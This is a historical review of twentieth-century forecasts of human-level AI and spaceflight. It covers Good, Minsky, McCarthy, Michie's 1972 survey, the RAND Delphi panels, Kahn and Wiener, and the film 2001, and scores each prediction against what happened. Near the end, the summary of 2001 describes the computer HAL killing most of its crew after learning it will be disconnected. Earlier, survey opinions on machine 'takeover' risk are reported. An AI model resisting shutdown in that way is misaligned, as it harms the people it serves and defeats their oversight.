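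In a 1962 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good guessed a single year, 1978, for building an intelligent machine that people could educate and then ask to design its successor. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only a million of them in human form, so Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine equivalent to a baby to cost many times more than the lizard, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that.

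In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) wrote that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Muehlhauser, who dates the article to 1965, quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970, Good's estimate for its arrival was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

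| Forecast made | What Good expected | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 years |
| 1962 | A machine that learns like a child, then an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by the end of 2000 | 35 years at most |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 24 years |

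Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his forecast date by 16 years, so his horizon grew from 16 years to 24. If he had kept a 16-year horizon, his 1970 forecast would have been for 1986. The other eight years of delay mean that he had become more pessimistic. The two forecasts were for slightly different events, but this matters little because he expected one to follow soon after the other.

His ranges were too narrow even by his own later judgement, since 1994, the central date of his 1970 forecast, lies outside the range he gave in 1959. The 1959 forecast is too vague to score, because some people would call a present-day language model a really useful artificial brain. The 1970 forecast is much clearer and has still not come true, 32 years after its central date. AI has now helped to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but no machine far surpasses people in *all*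 intellectual activities.

### What Minsky wrote

Marvin Minsky, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. The word "may" makes the forecast hard to score, because someone who gave the event a 20% chance could have said the same. Minsky died in 2016, so the forecast covered 55 years if measured by his own lifetime.

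At a panel discussion the same year, he offered to bet that the IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the same computer with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who had just given a sceptical lecture, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long. The objection was fair, because the bet had no deadline and so could never be lost.

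Minsky made a firmer prediction in 1967. After listing what machines could already do, such as play games, learn to play them, and handle some mathematics and ordinary language, he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the forecast failed. Whether it has come true since then depends on how many compartments count as "few". The forecast is the best evidence of what Minsky expected in the 1960s, because he published it himself and expressed no doubt.

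### The *Life* quotation

The better-known forecast comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The journalist, Darrach (1970), wrote that Minsky had recently told him that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and reach genius level within months.

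Darrach said he checked this timetable with other AI researchers. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years". His article contains two forecasts, one for 1973 to 1978 that he attributes to Minsky and one for about 1985 from researchers he doesn't name.

Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print. Muehlhauser collected testimony from several people. The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky issued a letter denouncing the article, and the writer Pamela McCorduck mentions a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

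Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, also complained, telling McCorduck that the team had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything for him. Yet Darrach describes hurrying after the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour, then watching it push a ramp up to a platform so that it could reach a block. According to Crevier, the robot could barely manage straight corridors. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and claimed that with the right equipment it could travel around the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, laying plank bridges over crevices.

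A reporter who describes a demonstration that never took place may well have invented a quotation, but that doesn't prove he did. Minsky also had a reason to disown the forecast, especially once its dates had passed. But his 1967 statement suggests a much longer wait. In the article, he and Seymour Papert are starting a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and Papert says that it takes a page of instructions to explain that Mary did not eat her little lamb. It would be odd to start there while expecting a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978. Minsky also said he had told Stanley Kubrick, whom he advised on the film *2001*, that computers in that year would speak clearly but hardly understand what they were saying, though this is weak evidence because it is another later recollection.

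Minsky may have said something more conditional that Darrach turned into a definite prediction. Nobody can tell without Minsky's rebuttal or Darrach's notes. The forecast is best described as Darrach's report of what Minsky said, and it is poor evidence of what AI researchers expected in 1970.

### McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years

In the interview published in 1997, Minsky said that he had really believed at the time that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, with really hard work. He credited this "realism" to John McCarthy. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981. The earliest he found for McCarthy is from 1977, when McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and estimated that it would take five to 500 years.

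McCarthy was already using this range in April 1972, when he told Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, that the goal might take five hundred years but might take only five. He explained that some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made and that probably nobody had even identified the fundamental problems. His remark, made 17 months after the *Life* article, makes Minsky's account a little more believable, but it doesn't show that Minsky held the same view in 1970.

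McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years was a big change from the ten-year goal that Hans Moravec attributes to him in 1963. Its upper end was a hundred times its lower end, compared with a little over twice for Good's 1959 range. Such a wide range reflects McCarthy's uncertainty, but it would hardly help anyone plan a research budget, and nobody could show it to be too optimistic before 2472.

### The 1972 survey

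Michie wanted to know what the rest of the field thought. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to trace how Michie's questionnaire came about. In June 1972 Michie brought ten men, himself included, to the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Good was an old friend from Bletchley Park, and his article on the ultraintelligent machine was among the papers Michie selected. Michie gave the participants copies of the questionnaire for the first and last days. It asked them to place several developments, including machines with roughly the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years. He then sent the same survey to a larger group.

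In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". He presented the results as opinion only, since he thought there was not yet an objective basis for predicting progress. Muehlhauser gives the figures for human-level AI as follows (they add up to 101% because of rounding).

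| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The famous optimists were therefore not typical by 1972. Anyone who really did tell Darrach "give us 15 years" would have been in the most optimistic quarter or so of this group, and Good's 1970 estimate was also well below the median answer of fifty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argues that this should change how we picture the period. Sixty-three people answered the question about human-level AI, while a widely used collection of forecasts contains only eleven other predictions made before 1980. Many of those were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic. The survey's median was also longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, so these computer scientists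 were not just repeating "twenty years".

But more than a quarter of the group expected human-level AI within two decades, which is too many to dismiss as a fringe. The survey also took place sixteen years after the Dartmouth workshop, when Simon's deadline for a chess champion had already passed. We can't infer from it how many researchers agreed with him in 1960, and optimism may have been much more common then.

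The median is less precise than it looks, because the survey seems to have offered only five possible answers. Someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Grace treats the middle group as having chosen 50 years, which puts the median date at 2022. If that group's real expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Both dates passed without a machine that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Still, 42% expected a wait of more than 50 years, so the group's upper quartile is later than 2022, and so far the group has done much better than Simon or Good.

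Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. A person who was almost sure of human-level AI by 1992 and one who gave it a 51% chance would have given the same answer. The last answer combined people who expected a machine in 2030 with those who expected one in 2500. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that Michie published very little about his method. He didn't say how he chose the 67 respondents or how many of them worked on AI. If many were sceptics from neighbouring fields, the results would understate how optimistic AI researchers were.

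The survey asked about a possible "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of respondents thought the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

### Cautious voices in the early 1960s

There is no survey from the early 1960s, but some well-known people were cautious. J. C. R. Licklider allowed that the partnership between people and computers might last 500 years. He took his shorter estimate from a study group on Air Force research, which expected that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980.

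In 1963, Claude Shannon called the results of machine translation mediocre and thought that better ones would require programs with some notion of meaning. He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two from networks that imitated neurons, unless there was a breakthrough in knowledge of the nervous system. He thought that if machines ever became smarter than people and took over, it would be "a long way in the future".

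Shannon was right to expect a long wait for neural networks. Their most spectacular results came about fifty years later, and depended more on faster computers and larger datasets than on neurophysiology. Muehlhauser thinks that someone who had spent a week or more studying the field at the time would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky.

### The retreat from dates

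After about 1973, few experts discussed the idea that human-level AI might arrive within a few decades, partly because they better understood how difficult it was. Many of the first AI researchers had believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Michie explained what was wrong with this belief by comparing a trip to the Moon and back with a trip to the tobacconist and back.

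Michie wrote that the software that guided Apollo to the Moon was a masterpiece but needed little intelligence, because fairly simple equations described everything in its world and programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. Someone walking to the tobacconist, by contrast, may find the stairs blocked or the front door locked, and nobody can list every such surprise in advance. People overlook this difficulty because they have practised moving about and handling objects all their lives, and Michie compared them to grandmasters who are unaware of their skill. He thought that complete but very primitive working systems were "not very far off", but he gave no date of his own for near-human performance.

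Funding was another reason for caution. The applied mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing AI for Britain's Science Research Council, recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical uses. He was especially critical of Michie's work. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the review and several replies, including one from Michie. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes.

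American researchers also promised specific milestones. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) asked the US Defense Department's research agency to fund a list of them, starting with a demonstration that combined language, vision and action. Any funding proposal needs goals that the funder can check, so the list is weak evidence of what they privately expected. Optimism survived in some places. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974, when he was a first-year student. By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only demonstrations.

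Fewer people published forecasts with dates between 1971 and 1992. In the collection he examined, Muehlhauser found only three by individuals from those years. All three relied on the growth of computing power rather than on what AI programs of the time could do.

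## Two expert forecasts of the 1960s that covered both computing and space

Donald Michie's 1972 survey covered only computing, so it can't show whether experts were unusually bad at forecasting AI or would have misjudged any ambitious technology. Two large forecasts from the 1960s allow a comparison because they also covered spaceflight. In 1963 and 1964, Gordon and Helmer questioned one panel of experts about automation and another about space. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener included both subjects in a single list of a hundred innovations. In both cases, the predictions about computing have held up better than those about people living and travelling in space.

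### Questionnaires instead of a meeting

Olaf Helmer worked at RAND and Theodore Gordon at the Douglas Aircraft Company. They wanted expert opinion without the problems of a face-to-face meeting, where a good speaker can sway the group, people move towards the majority view, and few will publicly abandon a view they have just defended. The Delphi method replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires. Participants answer separately, the researchers summarise the answers without saying who gave them, and participants read the summary before answering again.

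The two men approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. More than half had ties to RAND, with 35 on its staff and seven working as consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, and William Pickering, who ran NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Engineers were the largest group at 20, followed by 17 physical scientists and 14 mathematicians and logicians. The breakdown by profession has no entry for computing, which was still a young field.

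Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the researchers asked the experts to suggest what might happen over the next fifty years or so. In the second, they listed the suggestions and asked how likely each was to happen in each of a series of periods. In the third, they announced any consensus and asked experts whose dates lay far from the rest to explain why. In the fourth, they passed on the minority's reasons and asked each expert for the year by which he thought a development as likely as not and the year by which he was 90% sure of it.

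On questions that the researchers asked more than once, opinions converged, and the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the original. The space panel's ranges shrank to 63% of their original width and the automation panel's to 73%, the smallest reduction among the four panels that Gordon and Helmer compared.

### A machine with an IQ above 150

The researchers first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become "the most significant source of intelligence on earth". At least a quarter of those who answered thought that the chance of this would never reach 50%. The researchers then replaced this question with one about when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. In the last questionnaire, they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could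 respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

Gordon and Helmer presented this as an example of better wording leading to agreement. The new wording did lead to agreement, but on a much easier question, since a machine could score 150 on a test without being an important source of intelligence for anyone.

The later narrowing of the range from 40 years to 16 is harder to interpret. The feedback may have persuaded some experts, but the panel's membership was also changing. Fifteen people answered the third automation questionnaire and 19 answered the fourth. The published percentages imply that about 26 people took part at some stage, of whom only four answered all four questionnaires and eleven answered just one. The space panel's membership also changed, with about six of its 29 members answering every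 questionnaire.

The earliest plausible date for such a machine is 2023, when the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult intelligence test and estimated its IQ at 155. That is 33 years after the panel's median and 23 years after the end of its quartile range. The estimate doesn't cover the parts of the test that use pictures and puzzles, and ChatGPT may have seen similar questions in training. But the panel defined success by the machine's answers, regardless of how it produced them, and a stricter reading would put the date even later.

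The final wording of the question also makes it much easier to check the forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which Muehlhauser gives as an example of a vague forecast. The phrase comes from the chapter in which Gordon and Helmer summarised their results, where they shortened a fairly precise forecast. Under the question the panel answered, a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, so this was never a forecast of human-level AI.

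### Sixteen forecasts and what happened

The researchers charted the median dates in order but printed exact years for only some of them. A span in the tables below means that the item's median fell between the dates of neighbouring items. "By 1984" means that the researchers included the development in their description of the world in 1984.

| Automation forecast | Median date | What happened | Verdict |
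|---|---|---|---|
| Shops linked directly to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974 to 1979 | Electronic card terminals from about 1979 | Roughly on time |
| Automated searching of legal information | 1974 to 1979 | The Lexis database opened in 1973 | Met on time |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | Translation by neural networks from about 2016 | Met late, by about 40 years |
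| Widespread use of robots as household servants, refuse collectors and sewer inspectors | 1979 to 1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from 2002, but few general household robots | Not yet met |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | ChatGPT's verbal score, 2023 | Met late, by 33 years |
| Automated highways and self-driving cars | 1990 to 2010 | Driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix, 2020 | Cars met late, by 10 to 30 years; highways not yet met |
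| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990 to 2010 | Newspapers on the web from the mid-1990s | Roughly on time, but on screens |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | Implants let some paralysed people control a computer | Not yet met, 16 years after the date |

| Space forecast | Median date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
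| A global system of communication satellites | 1968 | Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 | Met late, by one year |
| People land on the Moon and return | 1968 to 1970 | Apollo 11, 1969 | Roughly on time |
| A scientific space station for ten people | 1970 to 1984 | The International Space Station has a normal crew of seven | Not yet met |
| A reusable, manoeuvrable orbiting spacecraft | 1970 to 1984 | The space shuttle made its second flight in 1981 | Roughly on time |
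| A permanent Moon base for ten people | By 1984 | The longest stay so far is about three days, in 1972 | Not yet met, 42 years after the date |
| People land on Mars and return | 1985 to 1990 | No one has gone | Not yet met, at least 36 years after the date |
| Uncrewed probes leave the solar system | 1985 to 1990 | Pioneer 10 passed Neptune's orbit in 1983; Voyager 1 reached interstellar space in 2012 | Early, or over 20 years late, depending on where the solar system ends |
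| Propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | No one has made any | Not yet met, 36 years after the date |

Most of the computing forecasts that missed their dates came true later, sometimes decades later. Four of the eight space forecasts came true close to their dates, if Pioneer 10 counts as having left the solar system. The other four have not come true, and each would require keeping people or heavy equipment in space on a scale that no government has paid for.

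Gordon and Helmer noted at the time that the space panel agreed remarkably closely about events within the next fifteen years, and they attributed this to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. In other words, many of the panel's forecasts described plans, which helps to explain why they were accurate while the plans were funded and why the same experts' dates became useless once NASA's budget fell. The panel was less reliable about other countries' plans. It expected a Soviet crew to fly past the Moon in 1967 or 1968, before any American crew, but no Soviet crew ever went.

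Some panel members objected to the lunar propellant forecast because carrying the machinery to the Moon would be prohibitively expensive. They put the development at least fifty years away, if it ever came. Another minority thought a permanent Mars base was at least fifty years away because the logistics would be extremely difficult. These objections were more accurate than the median forecasts, but the researchers left them out of their summaries of the future.

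The panel also expected people to do some things that machines later did alone. Gordon and Helmer list crewed flights past Pluto as likely in their description of the world of 2100. An uncrewed probe, New Horizons, flew past Pluto in July 2015. Sending a probe avoided most of the expense of keeping a crew alive and required no return trip.

### Jobs and automation

The automation panel also expected office and service automation to displace a quarter of the existing workforce, with a median date between 1974 and 1979. Almost everyone on the panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most thought governments could prevent the worst by acting in time.

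The panel rated ten possible remedies. It gave the highest ratings to creating new types of employment and retraining people, and the lowest to laws to protect household and service jobs. Gordon and Helmer wrote in their own comments that most people might have to find meaning in a life that had become "economically useless".

Nothing like this had happened by 1979. The number of employed Americans had grown from about 69 million in 1964 to about 99 million. Computers had taken over a good deal of clerical work, so the forecast was wrong more about how the economy would respond than about the machines. The forecast is also hard to score exactly, because a clerk who changes jobs over fifteen years might or might not count as displaced.

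### How uncertain the experts were

The median forecast was about 20 years ahead for both automation and space, compared with 10 years for the weapons panel and 25 for the science panel. The automation forecasts clustered between 1975 and 1984. The space forecasts were concentrated at two extremes, with many developments expected almost immediately and many others more than fifty years away.

The experts disagreed more about distant events. Gordon and Helmer found that, on average, the width of the quartile range equalled the number of years until the median date, and the median lay a third of the way along the range. If the median was *x* years away, the range therefore ran from 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For example, a median date of 2000 was 36 years away in 1964, so the range would run from 1988 to 2024.

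The rule is only an average. The IQ machine and the lunar propellant both had a median of 1990, and the rule gives a range of about 1981 to 2007 for that year. The actual range for the machine was 1984 to 2000, so the panel agreed about it more than usual. The range for the propellant was much wider, from 1980 to 2020.

If the ranges reflected the uncertainty well, about half of the events should have happened within them, a quarter before and a quarter after. Eight of the panels' forecasts have a range that has now ended and a reasonably clear outcome.

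| Forecast | Quartile range | What happened | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global communication satellites | 1967 to 1970 | 1969 | Yes |
| Uncrewed craft that can inspect and destroy satellites | 1967 to 1970 | Soviet test, 1968 | Yes |
| Correction of some hereditary defects through genes | 1990 to 2010 | French doctors treated an inherited immune disease, 2000 | Yes |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1984 to 2000 | 2023 | No, late |
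| Propellant made on the Moon | 1980 to 2020 | Not yet | No, late |
| Controlled fusion power | 1980 to 2000 | Not yet | No, late |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1987 to 2000 | Not yet | No, late |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1983 to 2000 | Not yet | No, late |

Three out of eight is not far from half, but the direction of the misses is more telling. In all five, the development had not happened by the end of the range, when misses should have been split about evenly between early and late. The sample is small, and it is uneven because the researchers printed most of these ranges for developments they thought might have military uses. It also favours the experts slightly, because no development can come too late for a range that ends in "never". Commercial travel around the world by rocket, for example, had a median of 2000 and a range of 1985 to never.

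The 90% dates are a harder test of the forecasts than the 50% dates. Gordon and Helmer found that experts were typically 90% sure an event would happen by a date 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date. An event with a 50% date of 1984, 20 years ahead, would therefore have a 90% date of 2000, 36 years ahead. By this rule, the panel was about 90% sure of a permanent Moon base by 2000 at the latest, and of a Mars landing by a date between 2002 and 2011.

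Thirteen of the sixteen forecasts in the first two tables had medians that certainly fell by 2000. At 90% confidence, about twelve of them should have happened by the later date the rule gives, but at most six did. Applying an average ratio to single items is rough, and a different choice of items would change the count somewhat. But changing a few borderline verdicts would not close the gap, and the experts were plainly overconfident about how late things could happen.

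### Criticisms of the Delphi method

Some of the 82 respondents also had doubts. One preferred the opinion of a single expert to that of several experts "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers". Another predicted that behavioural scientists would soon discover that nobody could predict the future, because the future depends on discoveries and inventions that no one has yet made.

The two researchers accepted part of the first complaint. Each panel's questions covered such a wide field that no member could be expert in all of it, and people from other panels could volunteer answers. They suggested asking respondents to rate their own competence on each question. They also admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. This last omission hurt the Moon forecast, where a few members had identified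 the main obstacle.

They were less worried that a forecast might change what it described. For example, an announcement that the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon might lead Americans to redouble their efforts and win it. They said an expert could in principle allow for this by finding the probability that would still be correct after it was published.

Organisations soon applied the method to many other subjects. Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities* (1974), a handbook for NASA, recommends it for planning communications in the 1980s and 1990s. The handbook also warns that the organisers' biases can affect the choice of experts, the questions and the summaries, and that some experts may follow the majority. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous participant, but people who see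 the group's median can still move towards it because that is easier than defending a different answer.

Harold Sackman, who worked at RAND himself, attacked the Delphi method in his book *Delphi Critique* (1975). He argued that agreement among experts was no evidence that they were right, that anonymity let them avoid responsibility for careless answers, and that nobody had shown the results to be valid. He wanted organisations to stop using Delphi in its usual form until someone had. The 1964 record supports his first point. The panel agreed more closely on when the IQ machine would arrive than its usual pattern would suggest, but the machine arrived long after the agreed range.

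Sackman's criticism does not show that a meeting would have produced better forecasts. Gordon and Helmer never ran one for comparison, and they pointed out that ambiguity and bias affect ordinary expert advice at least as much. Their method left a written record of dates and ranges, so later readers could measure the errors in the forecasts.

Delphi treated each forecast separately, but one event can change the probability of another, as Computer Sciences Corporation explains. This weakness particularly affects any count of successes. A Moon base, propellant made on the Moon and a Mars landing all depended on governments continuing to spend heavily on crewed flight. When governments stopped doing so, all three forecasts failed. Counting these as three independent errors exaggerates how often the panel misjudged events. If the spending had continued, counting three independent successes would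 likewise have exaggerated its skill.

In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a more favourable review on RAND's own website, Bauman (2020) credits the experts with foreseeing artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translators. All three now exist, but Bauman leaves out the dates, and the translators arrived about forty years late. Bauman also attributes to one panellist the idea of lifting enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity. The science panel's median date for gravity control was 2063, but it was the researchers who suggested this military use.

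### From a median to "virtually certain"

Three years after the panels finished, Helmer made much more confident forecasts on the same subject at a conference in Tokyo. *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967) sorts developments into three groups by how likely they were to happen by 2000. A permanent colony on the Moon was in the top group, the "virtually certain", and people would "almost certainly" have landed on Mars. Highly intelligent machines that could work effectively with scientists and engineers were in the second group, which was very probable but not quite as certain. The third group, which had only a good chance, included a base on Mars, landings on Jupiter's moons, and a brain connected directly to a computer.

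The top group is roughly what the 1964 figures implied. The panel's median for a Moon base was no later than 1984, and the rule of 1.8 converts that to 90% confidence by 2000. But "virtually certain" leaves out the remaining doubt and some panel members' worries about cost. A reader in Tokyo could not have known that the claim depended on about 18 people, most of whom had answered only one or two questionnaires.

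Helmer's ranking of the groups was also wrong. He was surer of the Moon colony than of the intelligent machines, but only the machines exist. AI systems now work with mathematicians and scientists on difficult problems, about 25 years after the date he gave, while nobody has lived on the Moon for as long as a week. His ranking was reasonable in 1967, because engineers could explain in some detail how to build a lunar base, but nobody knew how to build a machine that would be a useful colleague.

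Helmer recognized one of the method's faults. He wrote that future surveys would have to account for how one development affects the chances of a second, by making the second technically easier or by making people want it more.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn worked at RAND before helping to found the Hudson Institute, a research organisation near New York. He was known for what Time's *The Futurists* calls "scenario writing", in which the forecaster dramatises several alternative futures. But the best-known part of *The Year 2000* is a plain list of a hundred innovations with a single deadline for all of them.

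The list's single deadline, 2000, has passed, which makes it easier to score than RAND's medians in one respect, but its wording makes it harder. One entry combined permanent crewed satellites, installations on the Moon and travel between planets. The first part came true two months before the deadline, as people have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. The rest has not happened. Anyone scoring such an entry has to decide whether to credit it for its easiest part or mark it down for its hardest.

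Richard Albright's judges considered about 45% of the forecasts correct overall, but the share was about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in every other field. Kahn and Wiener had expected businesses to use computers everywhere, households to have computers that communicated with the outside world, and people to carry pagers and perhaps two-way pocket telephones. They had also expected artificial moons to light large areas at night, individual flying platforms, and people hibernating for months or years.

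Albright's explanation is that computing and communications depended on a trend that was already well established. Components kept getting cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could predict many applications by assuming the trend would continue. According to Helmer, the cost of electronic components had fallen by a factor of 100,000 over the twenty years to the mid-1960s, and their speed had risen by the same factor. That is an improvement of about 78% a year in each.

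Spaceflight had no comparable trend. The United States reached the Moon quickly because its government greatly increased spending, not because each launch was much cheaper than the last. Forecasters who extrapolated from the space achievements of the 1960s were assuming, perhaps without noticing, that this spending would keep growing. The same assumption about computers didn't depend on a government, because customers were paying for each improvement.

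### What "90 to 95 per cent" meant

In calling Kahn and Wiener overconfident, Muehlhauser assumes they expected 90 to 95% of the innovations on their list to happen. Their wording leaves some doubt about this, because the percentage referred to their estimates, and each estimate was that an innovation was very likely. Someone can agree that a hundred things are each very likely and still expect a fair number of them not to happen.

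Suppose that they agreed with 92 of the estimates and that "very likely" meant an 80% chance. They should then have expected about 74 of those 92 innovations by 2000, plus perhaps a few of the other eight. If "very likely" meant 70%, they should have expected about 64 of the 92. Expecting only 45 would mean giving each innovation a chance of about 49%, which is too low to count as "very likely".

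So even on the more charitable reading, the forecasts were overconfident, though less so. The judges might have been too strict, and some of the failures may share a cause, as the space forecasts do. But the judges would have had to wrongly reject about one in five of the innovations for the list to reach even the 70% level. Muehlhauser's conclusion holds despite the ambiguity, although "expected 90 to 95% to come true" is a firmer claim than Kahn and Wiener made.

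Their success in computing is also narrower than it sounds. They left human-level AI off their list of a hundred very likely innovations and put "true" artificial intelligence on a second list, of developments they considered important but less likely by 2000. That was a good decision, and it helped their score. The 80% figure therefore measures how well they foresaw the uses of cheaper and more common computers. It is not evidence that they could have predicted when human-level AI would arrive.

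## The film 2001 compared with what was built

The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in April 1968, a year after Kahn and Wiener published their list, and showed several of the developments on it, including crewed space stations, a Moon base and long human hibernation. The director, Stanley Kubrick, wrote the screenplay with Arthur C. Clarke, who had answered RAND's questionnaires. In the story, scientists on the Moon dig up a black slab that someone buried four million years earlier. The slab sends a signal towards Jupiter, and a ship called Discovery, run by a talking computer named HAL 9000, follows it. HAL makes a mistake, learns that the two astronauts who are awake plan to disconnect it, and kills everyone on board except one of those two.

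### A fable with technical advisers

Kubrick wanted designs that engineers would find believable. In January 1965 he hired Frederick Ordway and Harry Lange, who had worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. In *2001: A Space Odyssey-Vision Versus Reality at Thirty*, Ordway (1998) recalls that the United States was then about halfway to its first Moon landing, and that planners already hoped to go back to the Moon and on to Mars. He and Lange took their inspiration from the centre's director, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. The film's spacecraft therefore show what enthusiastic engineers expected in 1965, three years before the film came out.

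Ordway persuaded dozens of companies to help, including IBM, Boeing, Honeywell, General Electric and Bell Telephone. According to *The Special Effects of 2001* (DeMet, 1999), many supplied documents and prototypes in return for having their products appear on screen. They wanted to advertise space technology, so they had little reason to tell Kubrick that their plans might fail.

The studio, MGM, presented the film as a forecast. In a 1968 brochure, it claimed that everything in the film could happen within three decades, and that most of it would happen by the beginning of the next millennium. Only the second claim, about what would happen, was a forecast, and it failed. In *Filming 2001*, an article in the film magazine *American Cinematographer*, Lightman (1968) reported that Kubrick had consulted more than 30 technical experts. Lightman called the film "an accurate forecast of things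 to come", with the possible exception of its neurotic computer.

Clarke himself predicted in MGM's *Background Information on "2001"* (1968), a publicity book for cinemas, that within 33 years people would be able to buy a ticket to the Moon and would be exploring the outer solar system. Kubrick was more careful, telling a friend, "It's not a forecast, it's a fable," according to Warner Brothers' production notes for *2001* (2001).

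Kubrick also departed from the engineers' best guesses when he thought the audience would prefer something else. The ship originally went to Saturn, but Clarke told Popular Science in June 1968 that viewers would not have believed the landscape there. According to the same article, the designers kept the spacesuits fairly ordinary so that viewers would find them believable. The film is therefore an imperfect record of what experts expected. It is fair to score the statements by Clarke and MGM as forecasts, but the film is better treated as a detailed picture to compare with what came later.

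### The spacecraft

| | In the film | In 2001 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger flights to orbit | A Pan Am spaceplane with 50 seats | NASA's shuttle, usually with up to seven people; one tourist on a Russian Soyuz | Capsules carrying three or four people, some of them paying customers |
| Space station | A wheel 305 m across, with a hotel | The International Space Station, half built, with a crew of three | The same station, 109 m across, with a normal crew of seven; China's Tiangong, with three |
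| Gravity on the station | Up to normal weight at the rim | Weightless | Weightless |
| Moon | A permanent colony | No visitors since 1972 | Four people have flown around it; no landing since 1972 |
| Jupiter | A 213 m nuclear ship with a crew of five | The Galileo probe in orbit | Two more probes on the way |
| Hibernation | Three astronauts, for months | Not possible | Not possible |

Al Jackson, who trained Apollo astronauts, and two other engineers compared the film's machines with real ones (Jackson, Mahoney and Rogers 2018). They found that the film's spaceplane, Orion, closely resembled the space shuttle. Both have a wing with a double sweep, and the angles differ by less than 10 degrees. Orion's pilots watch computer screens while it docks automatically, as Russian craft have done for decades. All three engineers admire the film, and the similar wing is weak evidence of foresight,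 since both vehicles had to glide down through the same atmosphere. But the screens and automatic docking were good guesses in 1965, when cockpits were full of dials.

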